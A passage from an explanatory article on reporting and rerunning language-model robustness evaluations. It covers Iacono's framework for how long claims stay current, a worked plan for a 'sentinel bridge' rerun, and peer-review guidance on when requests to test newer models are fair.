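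The second version is longer, but it will still be true in 2028. It also drops two claims the team had no evidence for. "Remain" implies a comparison with earlier models, and "brittle" implies that 8 points is a large loss for this task. If the team had tested four models from different companies and all of them lost accuracy, it could say so and name them in the next sentence.

### Iacono's framework

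Wording that dates a result keeps it true, but readers also want to know whether the result still applies. Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from the "currency" of a claim, meaning how well the evidence still supports the claim after models and products have changed. He sorts claims into four types. The robustness examples in the table are new.

| Type of claim | Sensitivity to new models | Robustness example | What he recommends |
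|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | High after a major successor | Typos cost a model 8 points | A note on newer releases, and a rerun if the conclusion may move |
| Behaviour of a deployed system | High when the product, access route or policy changes | Odd characters trigger refusals | Full configuration and a trigger for review |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Variable | Models judge entailment by shared words | Retest representative failures |
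| Effects on people and institutions | Often lower | Visible errors reduce doctors' trust | Assess whether the effect depends on the model's ability |

Authors first identify the type of their central claim and record the model and its settings. When the paper is accepted, they add a short note that lists relevant releases and product changes since they froze their data and says which conclusions these might affect. The note is useful even if nobody can run another experiment.

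If the central claim is both important and likely to change, the authors plan a bridge rerun in advance. This rerun, which Iacono calls a "sentinel bridge", is a small repeat of the decisive tests on a newer model. The authors also choose what will trigger it, such as a major successor, the withdrawal of the tested model, a change in its tools or a fixed date. They leave the original analysis unchanged and report the new result in a dated supplement, whether or not it supports the original.

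Iacono followed these rules in his own paper. He froze his data on 17 July 2026 and, ten days later, listed two Google models announced since the freeze. This shows that the note is easy to write. But his was an easy case, and he did not rerun anything, because his findings came from publication records and did not depend on how well any model performed.

He describes the framework as an unvalidated proposal. Nobody has shown that different reviewers would classify the same claim in the same way, or that a small bridge rerun predicts the result of a full one. It is also unclear which releases count as major. New models come out every few weeks, so a loose definition could require constant reruns. The retests of older robustness findings fit his classification fairly well, since many gaps shrank while at least one mechanism carried over to much newer models. That is some reason to use the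 framework as a planning aid, but not as a schedule for when results expire.

### Planning a bridge rerun

Suppose the support-message team calculates that running a spelling corrector before Model A is worthwhile if misspellings lower the model's score by more than 3 points. The team measures a loss of 8 points and recommends the corrector. That recommendation depends on Model A's current capability, so results from a successor could easily overturn it.

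The team decides on a rerun when the developer makes a successor the default or withdraws Model A. If neither has happened by November 2027, the team will review the paper then. Minor updates don't prompt this decision unless the developer announces a change in how the model handles text.

For the rerun, the team draws 400 of the 1,000 messages at random and uses both the clean and the misspelled version of each. Iacono suggests choosing cases that are especially likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult items and important failures. These cases can show whether a particular failure persists, but they would distort an estimate of the average loss. The team therefore adds 30 messages where an error would be serious, such as reports of a gas leak, and presents their results separately. To check the code and scoring, it also reruns Model A on the same items, or the anchor model if Model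 A is no longer available.

The conclusion depends on the 95% interval for the successor's loss. The recommendation extends to the successor if the whole interval is above 3 points, but not if the whole interval is below 3. If the interval includes 3, the team runs the other 600 messages. The table shows two possible outcomes, the first of which needs the larger test.

| Outcome | Messages | Right only when clean | Right only when misspelled | Loss (points) | 95% interval | Decision |
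|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 400 | 24 | 4 | 5.0 | 2.5 to 7.5 | Run the other 600 |
| 1 | All 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.6 | Keep the corrector |
| 2 | First 400 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 | No corrector needed |

Checking the results twice slightly raises the chance of a wrong decision, so a careful plan would use somewhat wider intervals. Neither outcome changes the paper's findings about Model A or provides evidence about models from other companies.

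### When a request for newer models is fair

Many reviewers already ask for newer models, with or without such a plan. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major language-processing conferences, tells reviewers that they can reasonably ask for a comparison with a closed model only if it "directly bears on the claim". It notes that such comparisons may mean little because of contamination and missing information about the models, and it rejects the assumption that scientific questions can only be asked of the best models.

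Other entries in the guidelines support the same restraint. Reviewers can suggest an extra experiment, but its absence is a reason for rejection only if the paper's claim depends on it. Failing to beat the best published result is not a weakness if the authors never claimed to.

But the guidelines also tell reviewers to look for models chosen without a stated reason, poorly tuned baselines, and claims about a wider population than the one tested. One example is a study that tests language models of a certain size but draws conclusions about language models in general.

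These rules fit the advice from Dong and colleagues that a request for another model has to follow from the paper's claim. If a paper claims more than its models can support, the authors can test a current model or narrow the claim. A good review would offer both options, since narrowing the claim requires no new experiments. A request is also fair if a paper recommends a method for use today and a newer model may no longer need it. But if a paper studies how a known set of training data affects robustness, adding a closed model with secret training data would not help answer the question, and a reviewer who writes "It would be interesting to see GPT-6.2 Astra" is asking only out of reflex.

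Contamination is a weaker objection when the reviewer only wants to know whether a failure still exists. A closed model may have seen the test items, which would normally help it, so if it still fails, the failure is probably real. A pass is harder to interpret because it may only reflect that exposure.

ACL Rolling Review expects authors to know closely related work published at least three months before the submission deadline. For resubmitted papers, the original deadline still applies, and returning reviewers should not normally raise new issues. These rules concern publications, but a similar cutoff for model releases would be sensible. Without one, a paper could need a new model in each round of review. A note at acceptance would cover later releases without delaying the paper.

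Conference checklists do not yet cover the details that matter for closed models. *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* (Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, 2023) reproduces the checklist that authors completed that year. It covers the number of parameters, the computing budget, the settings, and whether a score is a mean, a maximum or a single run, but not the date of the test, the access route or whether reasoning was on. Its questions suit models that researchers train themselves better than models they reach through a company's interface.

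Government guidance is more recent but voluntary. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. The international guidance from July builds on this draft and recommends keeping complete logs, including those of any judge model, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it can't settle how widely a robustness paper may generalise.

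### What these duties cost

Recording the settings takes little effort during the experiment but is sometimes impossible afterwards. Duplicate forms are a bigger burden. Researchers reporting a medical prediction study may already have to follow TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline with 19 main items and 50 subitems. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore hope that existing guidelines will incorporate VERSIO-AI, so that it remains a separate form only where no guideline applies.

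A bridge rerun costs more. The support-message team needs 800 model calls for the successor's first 400 message pairs and another 800 to repeat Model A. The fees for short messages may be small, but someone has to rerun the code and check the scores, perhaps after the grant has ended and the student who wrote the code has left. The authors have to pay for this work themselves unless a funder plans for it.

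Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to require disclosure and provide access to paid models. They warn that without that access, a few wealthy groups with industry ties may do most evaluations of frontier models, while independent researchers test whatever is free. Their concern is plausible, but they have not measured how much funding or disclosure rules would change which models researchers choose.

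Reviewers have little time for additional checks. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and describes a reviewing crisis in which submissions are growing far faster than the number of people able to review them. A submission form could automatically flag a missing model version or test date. Reviewers would then only have to judge whether the claim matches the evidence, which a form can't do.

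The international guidance does not say what evaluators with little money should do first. For a robustness study, the sensible priority is to record what nobody can recover later: the exact model identifier, the dates, the settings and the raw answers. The rerun can wait, and someone other than the original authors can do it. If the authors publish the items and the scoring code, a company that relies on the spelling corrector can test the successor model itself before deciding whether to keep paying for the corrector.
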